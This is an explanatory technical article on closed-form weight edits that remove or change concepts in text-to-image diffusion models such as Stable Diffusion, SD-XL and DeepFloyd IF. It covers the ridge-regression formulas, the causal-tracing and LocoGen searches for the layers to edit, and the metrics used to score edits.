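# Closed-form layer editing of text-to-image models and the feasibility of neuron-level concept edits

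## How does a prompt steer the image, and what in the model could be edited?

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Several well-known models, including Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SD-XL and DeepFloyd IF, have public weights, so anyone can modify them, and anyone with a suitable graphics card can run them. They learned many concepts from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. In this field, a concept is anything a user can request in a prompt and someone may want to remove or change, such as a painter's style, an object, a person or a fact.

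Such requests arise for several reasons. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) mentions an artist who asks a model's owner to delete their style. The paper's test prompts also include trademarked characters, such as Snoopy, and facts that go out of date, such as the identity of the British monarch. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) adds nudity, violence and private material.

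A filter around the model can prevent unwanted images while the owner runs the model on a server. Once the weights are public, users can switch such safeguards off, as Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding NeMo* for protections against copied training images. Retraining without the unwanted images would be cleaner but would take a great deal of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, report that training the strongest diffusion models of that time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics card. SD-XL went through 800,000 training steps before its final stage, according to Podell, English and colleagues (2023) in *SDXL*.

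That leaves changing the finished weights. Fine-tuning does this with many small gradient steps on a training objective, while a closed-form edit computes new values for a few matrices from a formula, with no training. Following one prompt through a model helps show why such a formula can exist.

### From the prompt to the picture

When Stable Diffusion v1.5 receives the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a neural network called the text encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, called a text embedding. The encoder is CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs to tell which caption belongs to which image. CLIP has room for 77 tokens, and each embedding has 768 coordinates, so the prompt becomes a table $c$ with 77 rows and 768 columns.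 The encoder runs once, and $c$ stays the same after that.

The image starts as random noise. A second network, the U-Net, takes in the noisy image, the current step number and $c$, and predicts which part of the image is noise. A sampling rule removes some of that noise, and the process repeats; Podell and colleagues use 50 steps in their comparisons. To train the U-Net, its developers added known noise to images and penalised the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. The network is called a U-Net because it lowers the resolution in stages and then raises it again. In Stable Diffusion, all of this happens on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues introduced the compression to save computation.

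At each step the U-Net in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, write the combination as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon(z_t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $w$ is the guidance weight. With $w=1$ the second term vanishes. With a larger $w$ the sampler exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, which improves the match with the text and, past some point, gives garish pictures. Guidance also magnifies whatever an edit changes in the prediction with the prompt.

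### Where the image meets the text

The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each one computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=zW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V.$$

Here $z$ holds the image features, one row per position, and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. Each position produces a query, which is a row of $Q$. Each token produces a key and a value, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. For example, an image patch whose query matches the key of "house" receives mostly the value vector of "house". The layer splits the coordinates among several heads that do this in parallel, as the textbook *Generative Models*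 (2026) describes for Stable Diffusion 1.

The queries change at every step because the image changes, but the keys and values stay fixed. They are linear maps of $c$, and neither $c$ nor the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ change during generation. An editor can therefore work out, before any image exists, which key and value the token "gogh" will produce in a given layer, and then solve for weights that would produce something else. Most other parts of the U-Net cannot be edited this directly. Basu and colleagues note that the layers they had found with an older tracing method contain nonlinear functions, which rule out a closed-form update.

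An editor could also change the text encoder, which would affect all cross-attention layers at once, or fine-tune the whole U-Net. The key and value matrices are the narrowest point the text must pass through. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that in most text-to-image models, the noise predictor gets its guidance only through these matrices.

### Three open models

In SD-XL and DeepFloyd IF, the prompt reaches the U-Net through a second channel besides cross-attention. Both models condense the whole prompt into one pooled vector and feed it to the U-Net along with the step number. Editing the key and value matrices does not change this channel.

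| | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SD-XL | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | T5-XXL |
| Attention among tokens | causal | causal | two-way |
| Layers in which the image reads the text | 16 | 70 | 22 |
| Pooled text vector as well | no | yes | yes |
| Image under construction | compressed latent | compressed latent | 64-pixel image, which two further models enlarge |

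Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers in its U-Net, with six on the way down, one at the bottom and nine on the way up. SD-XL's U-Net is about three times as large, with 2.6 billion parameters. Podell and colleagues moved most of its attention to the coarser resolutions, with ten consecutive blocks at the lowest level. SD-XL also joins the outputs of its two text encoders end to end, so each token's embedding has 2,048 coordinates.

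DeepFloyd IF is an open replication of Imagen, the Google model by Saharia and colleagues. Basu and colleagues list 44 key and value matrices in DeepFloyd IF's U-Net, two for each of 22 layers. According to PaddleNLP's copy of the model card, these layers are hybrids in which image positions attend to the text and to one another in the same operation. Newer models such as SD3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer.

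Attention among tokens, listed in the table, also occurs inside the text encoder, where a token's vector takes up information from other tokens. In CLIP this attention is causal, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The embedding of "house" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with Van Gogh or Monet, while the embedding of "gogh" can carry the meaning of the entire phrase.

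T5 is a language model trained only on text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes its encoder as using a fully visible mask, which lets every token attend to every other token. Basu and colleagues plotted the attention in the encoder's last layer for the prompt "a house in the style of van gogh" and found substantial weights in both directions. The embedding of "house" can therefore already contain some information about Van Gogh.

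With CLIP, the natural target for rewriting a style is the last token of the artist's name, such as "gogh", while with T5 the style may be in any of the embeddings. Even in CLIP, the end marker after "gogh" can also carry the style. Targeting one token is therefore a convenience, and the only way to tell whether it is enough is to check the edited images.

### What counts as a neuron

If editing a few matrices is enough, editing a few neurons inside them may be too. Papers in this area use "neuron" for three different things, which vary considerably in size.

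Basu and colleagues and Hintersdorf and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an output coordinate of a key or value matrix. In the wider cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5, such a matrix has 1,280 columns, each holding the 768 weights of one neuron. A neuron outputs one number per token, and for a given prompt that number is the same at every denoising step. A neuron can be switched off by setting its output to zero during generation, or permanently by setting its column to zero.

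Other studies use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. The U-Net's transformer blocks contain these layers alongside attention layers. Each feed-forward layer applies two linear maps, with a nonlinear function between them, to each image position separately. A hidden unit is one coordinate between the two maps. The prompt affects it only after cross-attention has mixed text into the image features, and its activity varies across positions and steps.

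A few studies count single weights, of which the key matrix just described has 983,040. Zeroing 1,000 scattered weights to remove a concept changes about as many numbers as switching off one or two output coordinates, so a count of "neurons" means little without its unit. Here, "neuron" means an output coordinate unless a study uses another unit.

### How studies score an edit

An edit has to remove its target without causing collateral changes, which are changes to anything else. Judging both takes more images than people can check by hand, so studies rely on automatic measures, each with its own gaps.

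CLIP-Score measures how well an image matches a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it for grading captions. CLIP turns the image and the text into one vector each, $v$ and $u$, and the score is

$$2.5 \times \max(\cos(u,v),\,0).$$

The observed cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Editing studies often use a scale of 0 to 100, and the 30.04 that Basu and colleagues report for an unedited model on everyday prompts looks like the cosine times 100. An edit meant to remove a style or an object counts as successful if the score against the original prompt falls, while an edit meant to update a fact counts as successful if the score against the new fact rises.

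A fall in CLIP score doesn't show whether the edit removed Van Gogh's brushwork or ruined the picture. CLIP is also bad at counting, as Saharia and colleagues note, and it misses some obvious errors. Hessel and colleagues tested it on FOIL, a dataset in which Shekhar and colleagues had made true captions false by changing one noun phrase, such as switching "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The true caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs, so CLIP missed about one swap in eight. Using CLIP to evaluate Stable Diffusion is also somewhat circular, because the model that computes the score is closely related to the text encoder in the model under test.

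Unlearning accuracy relies on a classifier instead. It is the share of images generated from prompts for the removed concept that the classifier no longer recognises as that concept. Retain accuracy is the share of images of other concepts that the classifier still recognises. Zhang and colleagues split retain accuracy in two, using a test bed of 60 styles and 20 objects. In-domain retain accuracy covers the remaining concepts of the same kind as the removed one, such as the other styles when a style is removed, and cross-domain retain accuracy covers concepts of the other kind.

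Their results show why unlearning accuracy should never be the only measure of a method. For styles, the fine-tuning method ESD and the closed-form edit UCE had nearly equal unlearning accuracy, at 98.58% and 98.40%. But in-domain retain accuracy was 80.97% for ESD and 60.22% for UCE, and cross-domain retain accuracy was 93.96% for ESD and 47.71% for UCE.

A method can also have high unlearning accuracy but produce poor images. After ESD had removed an object, the classifier often labelled the results "Sea" or "Trees" because they had no clear object and looked like waves or foliage. The accuracy figure also applies only to the prompts tested. When Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial prompts, wordings chosen to bring the concept back, unlearning accuracy fell below 60% for all nine methods they compared.

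The classifier itself is a weak point, especially for styles. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It identified the right style for 85.4% of test paintings but only 56.7% of images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.0. With their own, more uniform dataset, accuracy on generated images was 98%. That is a good reason to use the dataset, but its styles are photo effects from a commercial service and may be easier to tell apart than the styles of real painters.

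Thresholds also differ. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if the artist is among the classifier's ten most likely guesses, but counts a church as present only if it is the top guess. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Retain accuracy covers only the concepts on the test list, but unintended changes tend to affect closely related concepts, which may not be on it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an edit against "red car" that also damaged "red bus". CLIP-Score on a broad set of everyday prompts mainly reflects whether the model is still usable at all, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) observes, so it cannot replace a test of related concepts. That paper adds such a test, which checks, for example, cameras after guns have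 been removed.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones. An image classifier turns each image into a vector of features, and FID is the distance between the two sets of vectors, computed from their means and covariances, so a lower score is better. FID does not measure how well an image matches its prompt, and it can disagree with human preference. In a vote run by Podell and colleagues, SD-XL won 85% of the choices against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, counting its versions with and without the optional refinement stage, yet it had the worst FID of the three models. FID also depends on the reference images. Imagen scored 7.27 on everyday photographs, while the nine methods in *UnlearnCanvas* scored between 54 and 182 on stylised pictures, so the gap between these scores is not evidence of damage from editing.

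## What is a closed-form edit, and how is it computed?

A closed-form edit changes a key or value matrix so that the embedding of one phrase produces the keys or values of another. The editor solves for the matrix that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the keys or values produced and the desired ones.

### TIME: mapping one phrase onto another

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced this kind of edit for text-to-image models with a method called TIME. TIME is meant to change what a model assumes when the prompt leaves something open. For example, Stable Diffusion usually draws red roses for "a pack of roses". To get blue ones, the editor supplies this source prompt and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses".

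TIME pairs each token of the source prompt with the same token in the destination prompt, such as "roses" with "roses". It discards "blue", which has no partner. The edit still includes the colour because "roses" comes after "blue", so its embedding already contains the colour.

For each pair, TIME passes the destination embedding through the old matrices and uses the resulting key and value as targets for the source embedding. It then solves for new matrices that map the source embedding close to these targets without moving far from the old weights. Orgad and colleagues did this in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose key and value matrices hold 2.2% of the model's parameters, in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. They also added three reworded copies of each pair, such as "A photo of a pack of roses", which helped the edit work with other wordings.

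The TIME paper started with 147 test edits and kept the 104 whose result the unedited model could draw when prompted for it directly. Each edit came with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. For example, after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", a puppy should be green and a cat should look as before. The paper then used CLIP to determine which of two descriptions each image matched better.

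| Share of images with the wanted result | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt itself | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts, which should change | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Neighbouring prompts, which should not change | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edit usually worked and often spread to related prompts, but it also spread to many neighbours. The formula explains both.

### LocoEdit as ridge regression

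LocoEdit, Basu and colleagues' method, solves the same kind of problem, but it edits only the controlling layers and uses one token from each prompt instead of all of them. A separate search has to find those layers first.

To remove Van Gogh's style, the editor collects prompts such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and gives each a counterpart, such as "a house in the style of a painting". Stacking one embedding from each original prompt gives a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows, one per prompt, and $d$ columns (768 in Stable Diffusion v1.5). The counterparts give a matrix $X'$ of the same size. With $\hat W$ for the old key matrix and $W$ for the new one, LocoEdit minimises

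$$\|XW - X'\hat W\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W-\hat W\|^2,$$

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. The first term compares the keys that the old phrase will get from the new matrix with the keys that the replacement gets from the old one. The second term penalises changes to the weights, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Statisticians know this as ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty that keeps the coefficients from growing too large. Here the penalty applies to the change in the weights, so the solution stays near $\hat W$ instead of near zero.

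At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero. Leaving out a common factor of two, this means

$$X^\top(XW - X'\hat W) + \lambda(W-\hat W) = 0.$$

Moving the terms with $W$ to one side gives

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,W = X^\top X'\hat W + \lambda \hat W,$$

and therefore

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top X'\hat W + \lambda \hat W).$$

The inverse always exists for positive $\lambda$, because $X^\top X$ has no negative eigenvalues and adding $\lambda I$ raises each by $\lambda$. Orgad and colleagues use this argument to prove that TIME's solution is unique. Without $\lambda$, the inverse would usually not exist. Ten prompts, for example, can constrain at most ten directions of a 768-dimensional space, so infinitely many matrices would fit them equally well. The penalty selects the one closest to the old weights.

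The formula in the LocoEdit paper uses inconsistent notation. Basu and colleagues define a matrix $Y_{\text{orig}}$ but then use $Y_{\text{target}}$, which they never define, and they write the penalty as $\lambda_1$ in one place and $\lambda_K$ in another. The formula solves their problem only if $Y_{\text{target}}$ is $X'\hat W$ and the two penalties are equal. Code that uses the old outputs $X\hat W$ for $Y_{\text{target}}$ returns $\hat W$ and leaves the model unchanged. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) give a consistent version in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. It looks different only because they write embeddings as columns, which transposes every matrix.

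Factoring out $\hat W$ makes the edit easier to picture:

$$W = M\hat W,\qquad M = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top X' + \lambda I).$$

$M$ depends only on the text embeddings and $\lambda$. LocoEdit uses the same $\lambda$ for keys and values, so the same $M$ applies to every matrix it edits. An edited layer maps an embedding $u$ to $uM\hat W$, which is the old layer's output for $uM$. The edit therefore has the same effect as replacing each text embedding $u$ with $uM$ just before the chosen layers, but it is part of the weights, so a user cannot simply detach it.

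The edit is also fast, because most of the computation is solving one system with $d$ unknowns per column, however many images the model later generates. Kumar and colleagues report that LocoEdit takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per concept on several newer and larger models, after a one-time search of 100 to 400 seconds for the layers to edit.

### Why the last subject token?

LocoEdit takes the embedding of "gogh", the last token of the subject, from "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and the embedding of "painting" from the counterpart. UCE, the closed-form method introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), also maps last token to last token when a concept has several tokens.

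The choice fits CLIP's causal attention, and an experiment by Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* also supports it. They added noise to the subject's word embedding, which made the model ignore that part of the prompt, and then restored the original activations one place at a time in the text encoder. The right image came back only when they restored the first self-attention layer at the last subject token.

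The final embeddings may also hold the concept outside that token. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examined SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SD-XL that also uses CLIP. When a single token represented a whole expression, it was typically the last one, such as "square" in "times square". But in many cases, no token of the expression clearly represented it. The end marker often held nearly the whole prompt. *STEDiff* (2026) also reports that Stable Diffusion can produce a similar image from a single end marker.

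Early versions of Stable Diffusion also repeat this marker to fill the unused positions. In the Van Gogh prompt, the copies fill nearly 70 of the 77 positions. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) finds that in v1.4 the copies' embeddings are nearly identical to the original's, which strengthens the marker's influence on the image. Version 2.1 fills the unused positions with a neutral symbol instead.

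LocoEdit sets no target for these positions. Their keys and values change only to the extent that their embeddings resemble those in $X$.

### What the edit does to every other embedding

Subtracting $\hat W$ from the solution gives the change itself:

$$W-\hat W = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top (X'-X)\hat W.$$

With a single prompt, $X$ is one row $x$ and $X'$ is one row $x'$. Multiplying out shows that

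$$(x^\top x+\lambda I)\,x^\top = (\|x\|^2+\lambda)\,x^\top,$$

so applying the inverse to $x^\top$ just divides it by $\|x\|^2+\lambda$. The change becomes

$$W-\hat W = \frac{x^\top (x'-x)\hat W}{\|x\|^2+\lambda}.$$

This is a column times a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. To see what it does to another concept, multiply it from the left by that concept's embedding $u$:

$$uW-u\hat W = \frac{u\cdot x}{\|x\|^2+\lambda}\,(x'-x)\hat W.$$

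The edit moves the output of each embedding $u$ parallel to the line from the old phrase's output to the replacement's. The distance depends on the overlap $u\cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If $u$ is at right angles to $x$, its output doesn't change, and if the overlap is negative, its output moves in the opposite direction.

A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the old matrix double the first coordinate and keep the second:

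$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x=(1,0),\quad x'=(0,1),\quad \lambda=0.01.$$

The old phrase produces $(2,0)$ and the replacement $(0,1)$, so the difference between them is $(-2,1)$. Since $\|x\|^2+\lambda=1.01$, the new matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{1.01}\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0.99\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Embedding | Overlap with $x$ | Old output | New output |
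|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the old phrase | 1 | $(2,0)$ | $(0.02,\,0.99)$ |
| $(0.8,0.6)$, a related concept | 0.8 | $(1.6,0.6)$ | $(0.02,\,1.39)$ |
| $(0,1)$, the replacement | 0 | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |

The old phrase now gives almost the same output as the replacement, whose output has not changed. The edit did not target the related concept, but that concept's output moved 80% as far as the old phrase's and lost nearly all of its first coordinate.

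If $x$ stands for Van Gogh, the embedding $(0.8,0.6)$ could stand for Monet, in which case the movement would be damage, or for the end marker of the Van Gogh prompt, which should move if the style is to disappear. The calculation is the same in both cases. Because an edit spreads through overlap between embeddings, an edit of "a dog" can reach a cat as well as a puppy.

The same spillover appeared when Orgad and colleagues used TIME to reduce gender bias. Editing "software developer" so that the model drew more women also made it draw more women as CEOs. Editing several prompts at once can affect as many directions as $X$ has independent rows, which leaves fewer embeddings unaffected. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits at once, the edited prompts still produced the intended result in 89% of images, but neighbouring prompts kept their original result in only 47%.

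### How much does λ matter?

Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for keys and values in every model because it gave the best edits. In the example, this leaves the old phrase about 1% short of its target. With $\lambda=1$, the old phrase would stop halfway, at $(1,0.5)$, and the related concept would move about half as far.

Real embeddings are much longer than those in the example, so a penalty of 1 has very little effect. Orgad and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight validation edits. For values up to 100, the share of related images that followed the edit stayed between 62% and 68%. It fell to 57% at 1,000 and to 33% at 100,000. The formula predicts this pattern if $\|x\|^2$ is in the hundreds or more, because the fraction $\|x\|^2/(\|x\|^2+\lambda)$ then stays close to one until $\lambda$ is large.

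At 0.01, the penalty barely softens the edit of the target phrase. It mainly makes the solution unique and keeps the computation stable. Orgad and colleagues found that their solution became numerically unstable below 0.01.

A small $\lambda$ can also cause problems when $X$ has several similar rows. For example, the embedding of "gogh" differs slightly between a prompt about a house and one about a tree. If the two targets differ by more than the embeddings do, the new matrix has to magnify the small difference to match both targets, and it will then magnify the same direction in other prompts too. A larger $\lambda$ limits this but weakens the edit.

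Raising $\lambda$ is a crude way to protect other concepts because, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, the penalty affects all embeddings equally, whether they represent a living artist's style or something no one is likely to request. Their method adds terms to protect named concepts.

### Why the solution is exact, and for what

The edit has a closed-form solution because keys and values are linear functions of the weights. The mismatch $XW-X'\hat W$ is therefore linear in $W$, so its square is quadratic and the derivative is linear. Setting the derivative to zero gives a linear equation that can be solved directly, and the penalty guarantees that the solution is the only minimum.

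If the layer applied a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to its output, the editor would have to match $\sigma(XW)$ to a target. The derivative would contain both $\sigma(XW)$ and the slope of $\sigma$ at $XW$. The unknown $W$ would be inside both functions, and in general the equation couldn't be rearranged to isolate it. The editor would have to approach a solution in many small steps, which amounts to training.

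A matrix can be edited in closed form even if it sits next to a nonlinear function. DiffQuickFix, the editing method in the 2023 paper by Basu and colleagues, changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer in the text encoder. The attention calculation just before this matrix is nonlinear, but the editor can run a prompt through it once, record the vectors that arrive at the matrix, and use them as $X$ in the same ridge formula. The edited part must be linear, and its inputs must be known in advance. In the U-Net's feed-forward layers, the inputs depend on the image, so the prompt alone is not enough to compute $X$.

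Even for the matrix, "exact" only means that no other matrix scores better on the chosen objective. The matrix can still miss individual targets when they conflict. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, compare this to a regression line, which minimises the total error but may not pass through any of the data points. They also prove that a protected concept that overlaps enough with the target still moves by at least a corresponding fraction, even when the objective includes terms for other concepts.

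### From the right matrix to the right image

An optimal matrix can still produce the wrong image, because the objective measures distances between key and value vectors rather than how the image looks to people. The edit's effect on the image also depends on the softmax, the rest of the U-Net and guidance, all of which can shrink or magnify a change. Unedited layers still receive the original prompt.

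*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that squared distance can be a poor predictor of how much an edit changes the image. Halving all the weights in the key and value matrices is a large change by this measure, yet the model still drew a cat much as before. A small rotation of each layer's outputs, which left their lengths unchanged, clearly altered the cat. The experiment tested only one concept.

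The results for TIME show a similar gap. When Orgad and colleagues gave the unedited model the related prompts with the wanted attribute stated, 94.7% of the images had it, compared with 69.0% for the edited model without the attribute in the prompts. Even for the exact prompt used in the edit, the figures were 98.1% and 88.1%. Since $\lambda$ was only 0.1, the penalty can hardly account for this ten-percentage-point gap.

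The model must also be able to draw the replacement. TIME did better on edits whose result the unedited model could draw reliably, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two success rates. A closed-form edit can redirect a phrase to something the model can already draw, but it can't add a new face or object, because it uses text embeddings, which contain no pictures.

Partial edits are especially hard to predict. For the gender experiment, Orgad and colleagues searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each profession until one validation prompt, such as "A photo of a CEO", gave roughly equal numbers of men and women. They settled on 60,000 for CEOs and 8,000 for carpenters. On five other prompts per profession, the share of women among CEOs rose from 4% to 35%. The share among teachers fell from 85% to 35%, well below the intended half.

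## How are the layers to edit found?

The LocoEdit formula can rewrite any key or value matrix, so an editor first has to choose which ones to rewrite. TIME avoids the choice by editing all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. Editing fewer layers leaves more of the model unchanged, but it works only if those layers control whether the concept appears. Researchers have used two main techniques to find such layers. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores the model's original activations one layer at a time. LocoGen gives a few layers a different prompt and measures how the image changes.

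### Causal tracing

Researchers first used causal tracing to find where language models store facts. In 2023, Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion v1.4 by comparing three runs for each prompt. In the clean run, the model generates the image as usual. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's words, such as "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the image. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but replace one layer's output with its output from the clean run at every denoising step. If Van Gogh's style returns, the layer counts as causal.

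To measure how much a layer $a$ restores, the study compares CLIP-Scores against the original caption $c$:

$$\text{effect of } a = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}}(a),\,c)-\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}},\,c)\,\right|.$$

The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues compared only the scores of the restored images. To set a cut-off for calling a layer causal, they had people judge whether each restored image matched its caption, using ten prompts per attribute. The cut-off was the lowest average score among the layers that passed.

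The main test used 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. The study mostly left out viewpoints and counts, because the model often got these wrong even without interference.

By the study's count, the U-Net has 70 layers. Besides cross-attention and feed-forward layers, these include self-attention layers, in which image positions exchange information, and ResNet blocks, which process neighbouring positions together. Causal layers were found throughout the network, with more in the upsampling path than elsewhere. Which layers were causal also depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring the cross-attention layer at the bottom of the U brought back only actions. The other cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect.

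This seems odd, since the text enters the U-Net through the cross-attention layers. A likely explanation is that a ResNet block passes on the image features built up so far in the clean run, so copying its output restores much of the right picture. A cross-attention layer adds only its own contribution, and the layers after it still receive the corrupted prompt.

Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise in all cross-attention layers after a causal ResNet block, and restoring that one block still brought back the requested object. Causal tracing can therefore find places where the model holds information about the picture, even if the prompt supplies that information elsewhere.

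### DiffQuickFix and the text encoder

Tracing gave a much simpler result in the text encoder. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer was decisive among the 24 layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4's CLIP encoder. Basu and colleagues found the same in the larger CLIP encoder of v2.1. Earlier tracing work on GPT-style language models had instead located facts in feed-forward layers near the middle.

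DiffQuickFix edits the output matrix of this single layer so that "Van Gogh" produces roughly what "painting" produced before the edit. The change reaches every cross-attention layer.

The edit takes less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods that Basu and colleagues compared it with. The same edit in the encoder's other self-attention layers left the images largely unchanged. For outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, the edit lowered the CLIP-Score for the old answer from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised the score for the new one from 0.22 to 0.29. DiffQuickFix also removed the styles of 50 artists at once, lowering the score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

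Prompts that avoid the edited words could get around the edit. "Starry Night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style after its removal, because the prompt shares no tokens with his name. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. DiffQuickFix leaves the U-Net unchanged. Basu and colleagues warn that an optimised prompt might therefore still bring out a removed style, and that anyone with the weights could fine-tune the encoder to restore it.

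### Where tracing failed

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models. Neither SD-XL nor DeepFloyd IF had a single decisive layer in its text encoder. They concluded that such a layer arises only when a model has one CLIP encoder as its only text encoder.

The differences between the encoders make that broad conclusion plausible, though it rests on only a handful of models. SD-XL joins the outputs of two encoders, so restoring a layer in one may leave the other's part of each embedding corrupted. In DeepFloyd IF, T5's attention runs in both directions, so the last subject token has no special position.

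Tracing the U-Nets didn't identify a usable target either. In DeepFloyd IF, no layer had a strong effect. In SD-XL, only about 5% of the 227 layers (roughly 11) were causal, but each of them could restore the image by itself. An editor would have to change all of them to remove a concept, because any layer left unchanged could still supply it.

### LocoGen: a different prompt for a few layers

*P+* (2023) suggested another approach with an experiment that gave different prompts to Stable Diffusion's low-resolution and high-resolution cross-attention layers. When the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the high-resolution layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. When the prompts were swapped, it drew a green cube. The low-resolution layers had determined the subject and the high-resolution layers its colour.

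LocoGen, the search method that Basu and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this kind of prompt swap systematic:

1. The editor writes a set of prompts that contain the concept and a counterpart for each. For Van Gogh's style, the counterpart asks for an ordinary painting. For R2D2 it asks for a robot, for Snoopy a dog, and for an outdated fact the correct answer.
2. The editor picks a window size $m$ and places the window over the first $m$ cross-attention layers.
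3. The model generates an image for each prompt. Layers inside the window read the counterpart's text embeddings, and all other layers read the original ones.
4. CLIP scores the images, and the search averages the scores. As with edits, a low score against the original prompt is good for styles and objects, and a high score against the new answer is good for facts.
5. The window moves along by one layer and the test repeats. After the last position, the search keeps the window with the best average.
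6. If even the best window misses a preset threshold, the editor tries a larger $m$. The smallest $m$ that meets the threshold gives the controlling layers.

A model with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M-m+1$ windows of size $m$. Stable Diffusion v1.5, for example, has 15 windows of two layers. Each altered image starts from the same noise as the original, so the swap is the only difference between them. The swap applies only to the prediction made with the prompt.

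Basu and colleagues describe the two techniques as measuring different kinds of effect. Causal tracing measures an indirect effect, which is how much of the prompt's influence on the image one layer's activity can carry when the rest of the model gets a damaged version of the prompt. LocoGen measures what they call a direct effect, by changing the text that the chosen layers read and observing how the image changes. "Direct" refers to where the experimenter intervenes. The change still passes through all later layers and denoising steps to reach the image.

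The second measurement is more useful for closed-form editing because LocoEdit has the same effect as replacing the text embeddings just before the chosen layers, and LocoGen tests such a replacement in advance. However, LocoGen swaps the entire table of embeddings, including the end markers, while LocoEdit fits its new matrices only to the last subject token. A successful swap shows that the layers can control the concept, but the edit may still achieve less.

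LocoGen also depends on every cross-attention layer receiving the same embeddings. This isn't the case in transformer models such as SD3.5 and FLUX, so Kumar and colleagues had to use a different search for them.

### The layers LocoGen found

Basu and colleagues applied LocoGen to five models. One of them, OpenJourney, has an architecture like Stable Diffusion v1.5's and was further trained on images from the commercial generator Midjourney. Each number below is the first layer of a window.

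| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | 3 (cat, Snoopy) | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

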